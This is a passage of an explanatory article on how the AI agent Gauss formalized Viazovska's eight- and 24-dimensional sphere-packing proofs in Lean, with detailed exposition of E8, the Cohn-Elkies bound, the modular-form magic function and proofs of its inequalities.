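# Math Inc.'s Gauss and the formalization of Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs in 8 and 24 dimensions

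## What is the sphere-packing problem, and what does it mean to formalize a proof?

Gauss, an AI agent from the start-up Math, Inc., formalizes mathematical proofs, which means writing them as code that a computer can check. By 30 January 2026, it had formalized Maryna Viazovska's proof that no arrangement of equal balls in eight-dimensional space is denser than the one whose centres form a grid called E8. Viazovska won the Fields Medal for this theorem in 2022. Gauss built on a human project that she and Sidharth Hariharan had launched in March 2024, and whose code became public on 13 June 2025. Gauss then formalized a second theorem, by Viazovska and four colleagues, about a 24-dimensional grid called the Leech lattice. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that the first run took five days and the second took two weeks. The announcements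 came on 23 February 2026 for dimension 8 and 2 March 2026 for dimension 24.

### Packings and their density

A sphere packing is an arrangement of equal balls that may touch but never overlap, in a space of any number of dimensions. A point in eight-dimensional space is a list of eight real numbers. The distance between two points is calculated as it is in the plane, by subtracting the coordinates, squaring the differences, adding the squares, and taking the square root. A ball of radius r is the set of all points within distance r of its centre. Nobody can picture this in eight dimensions, but mathematicians can work without a picture because every question about the balls is a question about lists of numbers.

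A packing is fully described by its centres and its separation, the minimum distance allowed between any two centres. The radius of each ball is half the separation.

The density of a packing is the share of space that its balls fill. Space is infinite, so the share has to come from a limit. Take a large ball B(0, R) of radius R around the origin, work out what fraction of its volume the packing covers, and let R grow:

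density = lim sup, as R → ∞, of Vol(packing ∩ B(0, R)) / Vol(B(0, R))

The "lim sup" is the highest value that the fractions keep coming arbitrarily close to as R grows. The definition uses it because an ordinary limit may not exist: an irregular packing can alternate forever between crowded and sparse shells, so that its fractions never settle. Removing a million balls doesn't change the density, and neither does doubling the size of all the balls and gaps.

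The sphere-packing problem in dimension d is to find the highest density that any packing can reach. In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026), Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues call this number the sphere packing constant and write it Δ_d.

### Which dimensions have an answer

In one dimension the balls are segments, and segments laid end to end fill the line. In two dimensions they are discs, and a square grid of discs covers π/4 of the plane, about 78.5 percent. If each row shifts so that its discs sit in the gaps of the row below, every disc touches six others and the share rises to π/(2√3), about 90.7 percent. This hexagonal packing is the best possible. Mathematicians often credit the proof to Axel Thue, although many hold that László Fejes Tóth gave the first rigorous one.

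The three-dimensional problem took much longer to solve. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of space. Thomas Hales proved this in 1998 with heavy use of computers, and later led a formal verification of the proof. Infinitely many different stackings reach the same density, because each new layer of oranges can go over either of two sets of hollows. Only one of them has centers that form a lattice, meaning a regular grid of points closed under addition and subtraction. This lattice, called D3, consists of all points with three integer coordinates whose sum is even.

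Viazovska settled dimension 8 in 2016. Within days she and four others had dimension 24 too: Cohn, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24*, proved that the Leech lattice gives the densest packing there, and that it is the only periodic packing to reach that density. (A periodic packing repeats itself in every direction. Without that condition uniqueness would fail at once, since anyone could take away a single ball.)

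| Dimension | Densest packing | Density | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | segments end to end | 1 | immediate |
| 2 | hexagonal | π/(2√3) ≈ 0.9069 | Thue; Fejes Tóth |
| 3 | D3 and the other orange stackings | π/(3√2) ≈ 0.7405 | Hales, 1998 |
| 8 | E8 | π⁴/384 ≈ 0.2537 | Viazovska, 2016 |
| 24 | Leech lattice | π¹²/12! ≈ 0.00193 | Cohn and colleagues, 2016 |

Okounkov (2022), in *The magic of 8 and 24*, lists the strong candidates for the dimensions between 3 and 8: D4 and D5, which follow the same even-sum rule as D3, and E6 and E7, two smaller relatives of E8. Korkine and Zolotareff proved in the 1870s that D4 and D5 are the densest lattices in their dimensions, and Blichfeldt proved the same for E6, E7 and E8 in 1935. The full problem also allows packings with no regularity at all, and ruling those out is the hard part. Packings can also be strange in higher dimensions. In dimension 9,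 one of the packings tied for the highest known density consists of two interlocking halves, and one half can slide freely along a coordinate direction without any ball hitting another.

Two preprints from the late summer of 2026 state proofs for dimensions 4 and 7. Both use the Voronoi cell around each ball's centre, the region closer to that centre than to any other. The cells tile space and each contains exactly one ball, so the density cannot exceed the volume of a ball divided by the smallest possible cell volume. In four dimensions a ball of radius 1 has volume π²/2. Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture*, argue that no cell is smaller than 8, which would cap the density at π²/16, about 0.617, the density of D4. They split the problem by how many balls touch the central one. For 22 or fewer,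 it is enough to estimate how much of the sphere the contacts leave uncovered. For 23 they use a certificate from numerical optimization, which they verify in exact arithmetic, and for 24 they show that the arrangement must be that of D4. *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 7* (2026) follows a similar plan, with a smallest cell of 16 and a density of π³/105 for E7.

Lean, the proof-checking software that Gauss also used, has checked some finite parts of the four-dimensional argument but not all of it. The reduction to balls that touch the central one probably needs the closest scrutiny. Neighbours slightly away from the central ball can be separated by a smaller angle, as seen from its centre, than touching ones can, so a bound for touching arrangements does not automatically cover them. No outside mathematician seems to have confirmed either proof yet, and dimensions 4 and 7 should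 be considered open until someone does.

In high dimensions nobody expects an exact answer soon, so mathematicians work on bounds. The simplest lower bound comes from adding balls of radius r until no more fit, then doubling every radius. The enlarged balls must cover all of space, because any point they missed would be at least 2r from every centre, leaving room for another ball there. In d dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies a ball's volume by 2^d, so the original balls fill at least 2^(−d) of space. For the upper bound, Kabatiansky and Levenshtein showed in 1978 that the density falls at least about as fast as 2^(−0.599d), and for decades others improved this only by a constant factor. Murtagh reports in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* that the first larger improvement came after 48 years, when OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 that its model Astra had found better upper bounds.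 According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model also wrote the argument out in Lean. The new bounds are tighter in high dimensions but don't give the exact answer in any of them.

### E8 and the Leech lattice

E8 has a short definition. Take all lists of eight numbers (x₁, …, x₈) such that

- the numbers are either all integers or all half-integers (integers plus ½), and
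- their sum is even.

The point (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) belongs to E8, and so does the point whose eight coordinates are all ½, since they add up to 4. The point (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) does not, because its coordinates add up to an odd number. Adding two points of E8 gives another point of E8, because two half-integers add up to an integer and two even numbers add up to an even number.

The balls can have radius √2/2, half the smallest distance between centres. The difference of two lattice points is also a lattice point, so the smallest distance equals the length of the shortest lattice point other than the origin. The coordinates of an integer point must have an even sum, so they can't be a single 1 or −1 with the rest 0. The shortest nonzero integer points therefore have two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the rest 0, which gives length √2. In a half-integer point, every coordinate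 has absolute value at least ½, so the squared length is at least 8 × ¼ = 2 and the length is again at least √2. There are 112 shortest points of the first kind and 128 of the second, so each ball touches 240 others.

This happens in dimension 8 because of how the holes in the packing grow with dimension. The integer points with even sum form the lattice D8, and the half-integer points are a copy of D8 shifted by ½ in every coordinate. In d dimensions, the point (½, …, ½) is √d/2 from the nearest points of the corresponding lattice. This distance reaches √2 at d = 8, which is just enough for a second full set of balls to fit in the holes of the first. In dimension 9 the holes are larger than needed, so half of the packing mentioned above can slide.

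The density now takes one line of arithmetic, once it is clear how many balls there are. The grid of all integer points has one point per unit of volume. The even-sum rule discards half of them, and the shifted copy brings the number back to one. A ball of radius r in eight dimensions has volume π⁴r⁸/24, and for r = √2/2 the factor r⁸ is 1/16. One such ball per unit of volume fills a share

π⁴/(24 × 16) = π⁴/384 ≈ 0.2537

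of space. A quarter may look poor beside the 74 percent of the orange stack, but it is about 65 times what the doubling argument guarantees in this dimension.

The Leech lattice takes longer to write down than E8 and is usually constructed from an error-correcting code called the Golay code. Like E8, it has one point per unit of volume, and the squared length of each of its points is an even integer. Exactly 24 lattices in dimension 24 have both properties. In 23 of them the shortest nonzero points have length √2, as in E8. The Leech lattice has no points of that length, so its shortest have squared length 4, and its balls can have radius 1. A ball of radius 1 in 24 dimensions has volume π¹²/12!, or about 0.00193, and because there is one ball per unit of volume, this is also the packing's density. Balls of radius √2/2, the largest the other 23 lattices allow, would fill only 1/4,096 as much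 space. Each ball in the Leech packing touches 196,560 others.

### Writing a proof for a computer

Mathematicians quickly accepted Viazovska's proof, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026). But to formalize a proof, someone has to rewrite the whole argument as code in which software can check every step.

A journal proof skips many steps that readers who know the subject can supply for themselves. Hariharan and his co-authors, for example, remark that the density of a packing is easily seen to be at most 1. A formal version has to spell out that the covered part of a large ball lies inside that ball, that its volume is therefore no greater, that the covered fraction is then at most 1, and that the lim sup of such fractions is at most 1 as well. A research proof has thousands of steps, so spelling them all out takes a lot of work, and any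 skipped step might hide a mistake. In *Mathematics and the Formal Turn* (2023), Avigad, a logician who has worked on formal proofs for many years, notes that Hales's team corrected hundreds of small errors while formalizing the proof of Kepler's conjecture.

Software for this purpose is called a proof assistant. *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) starts its timeline with Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. The proof assistant discussed here is Lean, in which definitions, statements and proofs are all code. Here is a very small theorem that the closure of E8 under addition relies on: the sum of two even integers is even.

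```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The brackets introduce two integers, a and b, along with the assumptions that each is even. After the colon comes the claim. The proof should follow the word "by", and at this stage there is none. "Sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean prints a warning and carries on, and later theorems may use this one as though it were finished, although the gap then passes on to all of them. People can thus lay out a long argument first and fill it in piece by piece, in any order. When no placeholder remains, the development is "sorry-free". This one needs three lines:

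```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha      -- a = m + m
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb      -- b = n + n
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩   -- a + b = (m + n) + (m + n)
```

Words such as "obtain" and "omega" are tactics, commands that build a piece of the proof so the user doesn't have to write out every logical step. The first two lines unpack what "even" means. The third gives m + n as half of a + b, and "omega", a tactic for simple integer arithmetic, confirms that the sums agree. Some tactics are large programs, and users can add their own; the sphere-packing team wrote one for arithmetic with complex numbers. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel, a small part of Lean, checks the finished proof against the basic rules of logic and rejects it if a bug in a tactic has made it faulty.

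Few people start from bare logic. Lean has a shared library, Mathlib, which human reviewers vet and which already covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good deal beyond. More than 600 people have contributed to it since 2017, and Math, Inc. put its size at about two million lines in early 2026. With Mathlib underneath, and the team's own definitions of packings, density and E8 on top, the eight-dimensional theorem itself fits on two lines:

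```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The theorem's meaning depends on how those names are defined. In the paper by Hariharan and colleagues, the prose places the centres at least r apart and then gives the balls radius r, which would make neighbouring balls overlap. The Lean definition correctly uses r/2. A human reader corrects such a slip without noticing it, but if it had been in the code, the kernel would still have accepted it. Balls of twice the proper radius around the points of E8 cover all of space, so the density of E8 would be 1, the highest possible value. The two-line theorem would still be true, but it would be nearly trivial and no longer about packings.

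Large formalization projects borrow some of their working habits from software engineering. They plan the proof in a blueprint, a detailed text for human readers that splits the argument into small linked statements, each with a pointer to its counterpart in the code. The blueprint comes with a graph, which Avigad describes in a system designed by Patrick Massot. Boxes stand for definitions and circles for theorems. A green border means the statement has been written in Lean, and a green background means its proof is finished. Blue means that all the prerequisites are in place and a volunteer can start. The project's website, *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean*, offers such a blueprint and graph alongside the public code. Contributors submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others review before merging them into the shared code.

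A new definition also needs a set of basic lemmas, which programmers would call an API, so that people can use it without unfolding it each time. For density, these would include the facts that it is at most 1 and that rescaling a packing doesn't change it. The kernel can accept a proof without these lemmas, but the next person who needs the same notion will have to develop them from scratch.

When an AI system does the formalizing, the name for it is autoformalization.

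In a later essay that Hariharan and colleagues quote, Avigad writes that the participants wanted to revisit Viazovska's results, understand them better, and build libraries for future work. They were not motivated by doubt about the theorem. Formalization can help even mathematicians who already have a proof understand it better. When others formalized a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's in 2021, Scholze reported that he had finally learned what made his argument work.

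## How did Viazovska prove that E8 is the densest packing in eight dimensions?

Viazovska's proof uses a single function on eight-dimensional space whose properties rule out every packing denser than E8. Cohn and Elkies had shown in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I* (2003) how a function with the right properties limits the density of all packings in its dimension. They conjectured that in dimension 8 some function gives a limit of exactly π⁴/384, the density of E8. Nobody could find such a function until Viazovska wrote down a formula for one in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (2016).

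### A function that limits density

The Fourier transform rewrites a function as a blend of waves. If f is a function on d-dimensional space, its transform f̂ is

f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πi x·y) dx

where x·y = x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d, and e^(iθ) is shorthand for cos θ + i sin θ. The value f̂(y) measures how much of the wave with frequency and direction y the blend contains, and f̂(0) is the integral of f over all space. The functions here are Schwartz functions: they are smooth, and they and all their derivatives shrink faster than any power of 1/‖x‖ as the distance ‖x‖ from the origin grows. The bell curve e^(−π‖x‖²) is one example, and it is its own Fourier transform. The transform of a Schwartz function is always another Schwartz function, so convergence causes no trouble.

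The Cohn-Elkies bound needs a real-valued Schwartz function f and a distance s such that

- f(0) and f̂(0) are equal and positive,
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever ‖x‖ ≥ s, and
- f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

If such a function exists, no packing in d dimensions has a density greater than the volume of a ball of radius s/2.

The proof is short and only needs to consider periodic packings, because their densities can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible. If we cut a huge box out of a dense packing and repeat it in every direction, the loss at the edges is negligible. The centres of a periodic packing form N copies of a lattice Λ, shifted by vectors v₁, …, v_N. We scale the packing so that the smallest distance between centres is s, and write V for the volume of space per point of Λ. Each volume V contains N balls of radius s/2, so the density is N/V times the volume of one ball. The theorem therefore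 amounts to showing that V ≥ N.

The main tool is Poisson summation, which relates a sum over Λ to a sum over the dual lattice Λ′, the set of all y for which x·y is an integer for every x in Λ. For any vector v,

Σ f(x + v) over x in Λ = (1/V) Σ f̂(y) e^(2πi y·v) over y in Λ′

The left side doesn't change when v moves by a lattice vector, and the right side is the Fourier series of that repeating function. Now set v = v_j − v_k and add up the equations for all pairs j, k from 1 to N:

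Σ_{j,k} Σ_x f(x + v_j − v_k) = (1/V) Σ_y f̂(y) · |Σ_j e^(2πi y·v_j)|²

On the left side, each x + v_j − v_k is the difference between two centres. It is zero in exactly N cases, when j = k and x = 0. Otherwise its length is at least s, so f is zero or negative there. The left side is therefore at most N f(0). On the right side, no term is negative and the y = 0 term is N² f̂(0)/V, so the sum is at least N² f̂(0)/V. Hence N f(0) ≥ N² f̂(0)/V, and V ≥ N because f(0) = f̂(0).

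E8 has separation √2 and one point per unit of volume, so its density is the volume of a ball of radius √2/2. A function that works with s = √2 therefore proves that no packing in eight dimensions is denser than E8.

Some papers use a different scale. Cohn and Elkies first state their theorem for packings with separation 1, without requiring f(0) = f̂(0). Their bound is f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a ball of radius ½. Viazovska constructs a function g for separation √2, with g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1, and converts it by setting f(x) = g(√2 x). In eight dimensions, this divides the integral, which is f̂(0), by (√2)⁸ = 16, so f(0)/f̂(0) = 16. The ball of radius ½ has volume π⁴/6144, and 16 times that is π⁴/384 again. The 2026 paper by Hariharan and colleagues states the theorem for separation 1 and then applies it to g without this conversion. Taken literally, that would give a bound of π⁴/6144, a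 sixteenth of E8's actual density.

### What the function must look like

The theorem gives no help in choosing f. Cohn and Elkies searched by computer among bell curves multiplied by polynomials, and in dimension 8 they came within a factor of 1.000001 of the density of E8. Cohn (2016), in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing*, lists the best numerical bounds beside the densest known packings. A few of them show how unusual dimensions 8 and 24 are:

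| Dimension | Densest known packing | Best Cohn-Elkies bound found numerically |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.740480489 | 0.779746762 |
| 4 | 0.616850275 | 0.647704966 |
| 7 | 0.295297873 | 0.327455611 |
| 8 | 0.253669507 | 0.253669508 |
| 9 | 0.145774875 | 0.194555339 |
| 16 | 0.0147081643 | 0.0251941308 |
| 24 | 0.0019295743 | 0.0019295744 |

In dimensions 8 and 24 the columns differ only by rounding. Mathematicians call a function that closes the gap completely a magic function.

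The proof of the bound also shows where a magic function must be zero. Apply Poisson summation to E8 itself, which is its own dual and has V = 1:

Σ g(x) over x in E8 = Σ ĝ(y) over y in E8

The left side is at most g(0) = 1, because the other terms are zero or negative. The right side is at least ĝ(0) = 1, because none of its terms is negative. Both sides must therefore equal 1, and every term except the one at the origin must be zero. The distances from the origin to the nonzero points of E8 are exactly √(2n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Averaging g over all rotations preserves its required properties, so we can assume g is radial, meaning it depends only on r = ‖x‖. Both g and ĝ are then zero at each of these distances.

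Because g is never positive from √2 outwards, it must touch zero from below at √4, √6 and later distances without crossing. These are double zeros, where the slope is also zero. At √2, g may cross from positive to negative, so a single zero is enough. The transform ĝ is never negative, so all its zeros must be double, including the one at √2.

Giving either g or ĝ these zeros is easy, but giving them to both at once is hard. The Heisenberg uncertainty principle has the same source: the more tightly one constrains a function, the less one can control its transform. Cohn and Elkies showed that in dimension 8, ĝ cannot vanish outside a ball, because the number of zeros of g up to distance R would then grow only in proportion to R, whereas a magic function needs about R²/2 of them. They could write down a suitable function in dimension 1, (sin πx / πx)² / (1 − x²), but found no workable analogue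 in dimension 8.

Later numerical work gave more clues but no formula for the function. Cohn and Stephen Miller computed the eight-dimensional function to fifty decimal places and conjectured that near the origin g begins 1 − (27/10)r² and ĝ begins 1 − (3/2)r². They found no similarly simple values for the later coefficients. In *The work of Maryna Viazovska*, Cohn (2022) recalls worrying at first that somebody else would find an easy solution, and later that nobody would find one.

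### Why modular forms can help

Applying the Fourier transform twice to a radial function gives back the original function. Any radial g can therefore be split into

g₊ = (g + ĝ)/2 and g₋ = (g − ĝ)/2

The Fourier transform leaves g₊ unchanged and reverses the sign of g₋, so they are eigenfunctions with eigenvalues +1 and −1. Both are zero wherever g and ĝ are both zero. This splits one hard problem into two, each with only one function to control, because the function's transform is the same function up to sign.

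Bell curves are a good material for building eigenfunctions. Let z be a point in the upper half-plane, the set of complex numbers with positive imaginary part. In eight dimensions

the transform of e^(πi‖x‖²z) is z^(−4) e^(πi‖y‖²(−1/z))

On the imaginary axis, where z = it with t > 0, this means that the Fourier transform of a wide bell curve is a narrow one. A weighted combination of these functions, with weights that depend on z, is an eigenfunction of the Fourier transform if the weights have the right symmetry when −1/z replaces z.

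Modular forms have this kind of symmetry. A modular form of weight k is a function φ on the upper half-plane that has a complex derivative everywhere, stays bounded as the imaginary part of z grows, and satisfies

φ(z + 1) = φ(z) and φ(−1/z) = z^k φ(z)

Because φ repeats when z increases by 1, it has an expansion in powers of q = e^(2πiz). Viazovska needs only a few standard functions, which are listed in the table. There, σ_k(n) is the sum of the k-th powers of the divisors of n. The sums for E2, E4 and E6 run over n = 1, 2, 3, …, and the sums for the theta functions run over all integers.

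| Function | Formula | Value at −1/z |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | 1 + 240 Σ σ₃(n) qⁿ | z⁴ E4(z) |
| E6 | 1 − 504 Σ σ₅(n) qⁿ | z⁶ E6(z) |
| E2 | 1 − 24 Σ σ₁(n) qⁿ | z² E2(z) − 6iz/π |
| Δ, the discriminant | (E4³ − E6²)/1728 | z¹² Δ(z) |
| θ00⁴ | (Σ e^(πi n² z))⁴ | −z² θ00(z)⁴ |
| θ01⁴ | (Σ (−1)ⁿ e^(πi n² z))⁴ | −z² θ10(z)⁴ |
| θ10⁴ | (Σ e^(πi (n+½)² z))⁴ | −z² θ01(z)⁴ |

E2, E4 and E6 are Eisenstein series, and their names resemble those of lattices only by coincidence. But E4 is related to the E8 lattice, because the coefficient 240σ₃(n) in E4 is the number of points of E8 with squared length 2n. For n = 1 this is 240, the number of neighbours each ball has.

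The discriminant also equals the infinite product q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…, which is never zero in the upper half-plane, so dividing by it creates no poles there. The extra term −6iz/π makes E2 quasimodular rather than modular. The fourth powers of the theta functions are modular forms for a smaller group of symmetries called Γ(2). Replacing z with z + 1 swaps θ00⁴ and θ01⁴ and changes the sign of θ10⁴.

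Number theorists had hoped since 2003 that modular forms would produce the magic functions. The obvious approach is to combine bell curves along the imaginary axis, using a modular form as the weight. This gives eigenfunctions, but with no clear way to control their zeros. As Cohn points out, it also uses only the symmetry between z and −1/z, not the one between z and z + 1.

### Putting the zeros in by hand

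Viazovska forces the zeros with an explicit factor. The function sin²(πr²/2) has a double zero wherever r² is a positive even integer, which happens at exactly the distances √(2n). For the eigenvalue +1, she takes

φ₀ = (E2·E4 − E6)²/Δ and Φ(z) = z² φ₀(−1/z)

and sets, for r > √2,

a(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) ∫(0 → i∞) Φ(z) e^(πir²z) dz

The integral runs up the imaginary axis. The sine factor supplies the zeros, but it seems to ruin the blend of bell curves, so it is no longer clear that a is an eigenfunction. Viazovska recovers the blend by writing the factor in exponentials:

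−4 sin²(πr²/2) = e^(πir²) − 2 + e^(−πir²)

Multiplying e^(πir²z) by e^(πir²) or e^(−πir²) shifts z by 1 or −1. The formula for a therefore splits into three integrals up the vertical lines starting at −1, 0 and 1, with weights Φ(z + 1), −2Φ(z) and Φ(z − 1).

An integral of a function with a complex derivative doesn't change when its path bends, provided the ends stay fixed and the function has no singularity in between. High up in the half-plane the integrand dies away when r > √2. Viazovska can therefore bend the outer lines so that they first run to the point i and then go up the imaginary axis. Above i all the paths coincide, and the combined weight is

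Φ(z + 1) − 2Φ(z) + Φ(z − 1)

The failed symmetry of E2 is useful here. Substituting its transformation rule into Φ gives

Φ(z) = z² φ₀(z) − (12i/π) z φ₋₂(z) − (36/π²) φ₋₄(z)

where φ₋₂ = E4(E2·E4 − E6)/Δ and φ₋₄ = E4²/Δ. None of φ₀, φ₋₂ and φ₋₄ changes when z moves by 1, so Φ behaves like a quadratic polynomial in z. For z² the expression (z + 1)² − 2z² + (z − 1)² equals 2, while the same operation on z or on a constant gives 0. The combined weight is therefore just 2φ₀(z), and

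a(x) = ∫(−1 → i) Φ(z + 1) e^(πi‖x‖²z) dz + ∫(1 → i) Φ(z − 1) e^(πi‖x‖²z) dz − 2 ∫(0 → i) Φ(z) e^(πi‖x‖²z) dz + 2 ∫(i → i∞) φ₀(z) e^(πi‖x‖²z) dz

These integrals converge for every x, including those with ‖x‖ ≤ √2, and Viazovska uses them to define the function a. In a written proof, any sensible path between the endpoints works, but the Lean version has to specify one.

The new formula is a blend of bell curves, so the Fourier transform acts on it in a simple way. Transform each bell curve and substitute w = −1/z. The point i stays where it is, −1 and 1 change places, and so do 0 and i∞. For the integral that starts at 0, the calculation is

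−2 ∫(0 → i) φ₀(−1/z) z² · z^(−4) e^(πi‖y‖²(−1/z)) dz = −2 ∫(i∞ → i) φ₀(w) e^(πi‖y‖²w) dw

Reversing the direction of the path turns this into the integral from i to i∞ in the formula for a. In the same way, that integral becomes the one from 0. The integrals from −1 and 1 swap, because φ₀ doesn't change when its argument shifts by 1. The transform only rearranges the integrals, so â = a.

For the eigenvalue −1, Viazovska builds the weight from theta functions:

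ψ_I = 128 (θ00⁴ + θ01⁴)/θ10⁸ + 128 (θ01⁴ − θ10⁴)/θ00⁸

Define also ψ_T(z) = ψ_I(z + 1) and ψ_S(z) = z² ψ_I(−1/z). The rules for the theta functions imply that ψ_T + ψ_S = ψ_I and that z² ψ_T(−1/z) = −ψ_T(z). Starting from −4 sin²(πr²/2) times the integral of ψ_I(z) e^(πir²z) up the imaginary axis, the same bending of paths leaves a combined weight of 2ψ_T − 2ψ_I = −2ψ_S above i. The result is

b(x) = ∫(−1 → i) ψ_T(z) e^(πi‖x‖²z) dz + ∫(1 → i) ψ_T(z) e^(πi‖x‖²z) dz − 2 ∫(0 → i) ψ_I(z) e^(πi‖x‖²z) dz − 2 ∫(i → i∞) ψ_S(z) e^(πi‖x‖²z) dz

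The substitution w = −1/z again rearranges the pieces, but now each one also picks up a minus sign, so b̂ = −b.

### Removing the extra zeros and combining the pieces

The sine factor vanishes more often than it should. It has a double zero at √2, where g needs a single one, and a fourth-order zero at the origin, where g must equal 1. The integrals correct both faults by becoming infinite at the right rate. Along the imaginary axis, the weight in a is

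t² φ₀(i/t) ≈ (36/π²) e^(2πt) − (8640/π) t + 18144/π² for large t

Integrating the first term against e^(−πr²t) gives a multiple of 1/(r² − 2), which cancels one of the two zeros at √2. The term in t gives a multiple of 1/r⁴, which cancels all four zeros at the origin and leaves a(0) = −8640i/π. The weight in b grows like e^(2πt) + 144, so b also has a single zero at √2, while b(0) = 0.

The magic function is

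g(x) = (πi/8640) a(x) − (i/(240π)) b(x)

Both a and b take purely imaginary values, so g is real. The first coefficient makes g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1. The second must make ĝ touch zero at √2 without crossing it. Each of the two terms in g has slope −√2/120 at √2. These slopes add in g, so it crosses zero, but they cancel in ĝ because the term with b changes sign.

Viazovska's paper and the one by Hariharan and colleagues both print a plus sign before the term with b. Viazovska's paper drops a minus sign when it converts the contour integral for b into an ordinary integral. With b defined as above, the plus sign would swap g and ĝ. Nobody could prove the printed version in Lean, because the resulting function would be positive at most of the distances where it must not be positive.

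It remains to check the signs of g and ĝ between their zeros. Put r = ‖x‖ and define

A(t) = −t² φ₀(i/t) − (36/π²) ψ_I(it)
B(t) = −t² φ₀(i/t) + (36/π²) ψ_I(it)

Then

g(x) = (π/2160) sin²(πr²/2) ∫(0 → ∞) A(t) e^(−πr²t) dt for r > √2
ĝ(x) = (π/2160) sin²(πr²/2) ∫(0 → ∞) B(t) e^(−πr²t) dt for r > 0

In B the terms that grow like e^(2πt) cancel, so the formula for ĝ holds at every positive distance. The sine factor is never negative and the exponential is always positive, so it is enough to prove two inequalities in one variable, A(t) < 0 and B(t) > 0 for all t > 0.

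The strict inequalities also show that E8 is the only periodic packing with this density, by an argument that Cohn and Elkies had prepared in 2003. Suppose a periodic packing reaches π⁴/384, and scale and shift it so that its separation is √2 and one centre is at the origin. In the proof of the bound every discarded term must be zero, so g vanishes at each distance between centres. Since g has no zeros beyond those at √(2n), every squared distance is an even integer. For two centres x and y,

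x·y = (‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − ‖x − y‖²)/2

is therefore an integer. The centres then generate a lattice in which all such products are integers and all squared lengths are even, and a lattice of this kind has at most one point per unit of volume. The packing already has that many balls, so its centres fill the whole lattice. In eight dimensions E8 is the only such lattice with one point per unit of volume, up to rotation and reflection.

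### Proving the two inequalities

Viazovska proved the inequalities with help from a computer. She expanded A and B for small t and for large t, keeping the terms up to e^(−5π/t) and e^(−5πt) respectively. She limited the total size of the omitted terms using bounds on the coefficients, such as 2e^(4π√n) for the n-th coefficient of φ₀. She then used interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks a guaranteed range for each number, to confirm for t ≤ 1 and for t ≥ 1 that the shortened expansions have the right sign and that the omitted terms are too small to change it. The proof is rigorous, but it gives little idea of why the inequalities hold.

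They look simpler after a change of variables. Replace t with 1/t, multiply by the positive quantity Δ(it), and write

F = (E2·E4 − E6)²
G = θ10¹² (2θ10⁸ + 5θ10⁴θ01⁴ + 5θ01⁸)

The condition A < 0 becomes F(it) + (18/π²) G(it) > 0, and B > 0 becomes F(it) < (18/π²) G(it), both for all t > 0.

The inequality with the plus sign is easy because F and G are both positive on the imaginary axis. On that axis, the theta functions are sums of positive terms, except θ01, which equals a product of positive factors. E2·E4 − E6 equals 720 Σ nσ₃(n)qⁿ, which is positive because q = e^(−2πt) is positive. The other inequality is harder because F and G have different weights and the constant 18/π² has no obvious origin.

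Romik (2023), in *On Viazovska's modular form inequalities*, proved the inequality without a computer by treating t ≥ 1 and t ≤ 1 separately. For t ≥ 1, Romik multiplies both sides by (π²/18)e^(3πt). The left side then never increases with t, so it is at most its value at t = 1, which is about 13,130 by known formulas for the Eisenstein series at i. The right side is always at least 20,480. For t ≤ 1, Romik replaces z with −1/z and makes a similar but longer comparison.

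Lee (2024), in *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings*, found a proof that also explains the constant. It considers the ratio F(it)/G(it) and shows that

- the ratio tends to 18/π² as t falls to 0, and
- the ratio strictly decreases as t grows.

Together these facts put the ratio below 18/π² for every t > 0, which is the required inequality. (The theorem at the start of Lee's paper prints this inequality with the sign reversed, as do Hariharan and colleagues, but Lee's proof deals with the correct one.)

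The limit comes from the transformation rules. Replacing t with 1/t gives

F(i/t) = t¹² F(it) − (12t¹¹/π)(E2·E4 − E6)(it) E4(it) + (36t¹⁰/π²) E4(it)²
G(i/t) = t¹⁰ θ01(it)¹² (2θ01⁸ + 5θ01⁴θ10⁴ + 5θ10⁸)(it)

As t grows, F, E2·E4 − E6 and θ10 shrink exponentially, while E4 and θ01 tend to 1. The quotient therefore tends to 18/π², the ratio of the remaining terms, 36t¹⁰/π² and 2t¹⁰. The 36/π² is, up to sign, the square of the coefficient −6i/π in the rule for E2, so the strange constant arises because E2 is not fully modular.

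To show that the ratio decreases, Lee uses the derivative F′ = q dF/dq, which multiplies the coefficient of each qⁿ by n. The ratio falls as t grows exactly when

L = F′G − FG′

is positive on the imaginary axis. Ordinary differentiation spoils modular symmetry, so Lee works with the Serre derivative, which subtracts a multiple of E2 to compensate: ∂ₖF = F′ − (k/12)E2·F. The second Serre derivatives of F and G satisfy

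∂₁₂∂₁₀F = (5/6) E4·F + 172,800 Δ·X
∂₁₂∂₁₀G = (5/6) E4·G − 640 Δ·θ10⁴

with X = Σ nσ₁(n)qⁿ. In the Serre derivative of L, the terms with E4 cancel and leave

∂₂₂L = Δ (172,800 X·G + 640 θ10⁴·F)

Every factor on the right is positive on the imaginary axis. Since Δ′ = E2·Δ, it follows that

d/dt [L(it)/Δ(it)^(11/6)] = −2π (∂₂₂L)(it)/Δ(it)^(11/6) < 0

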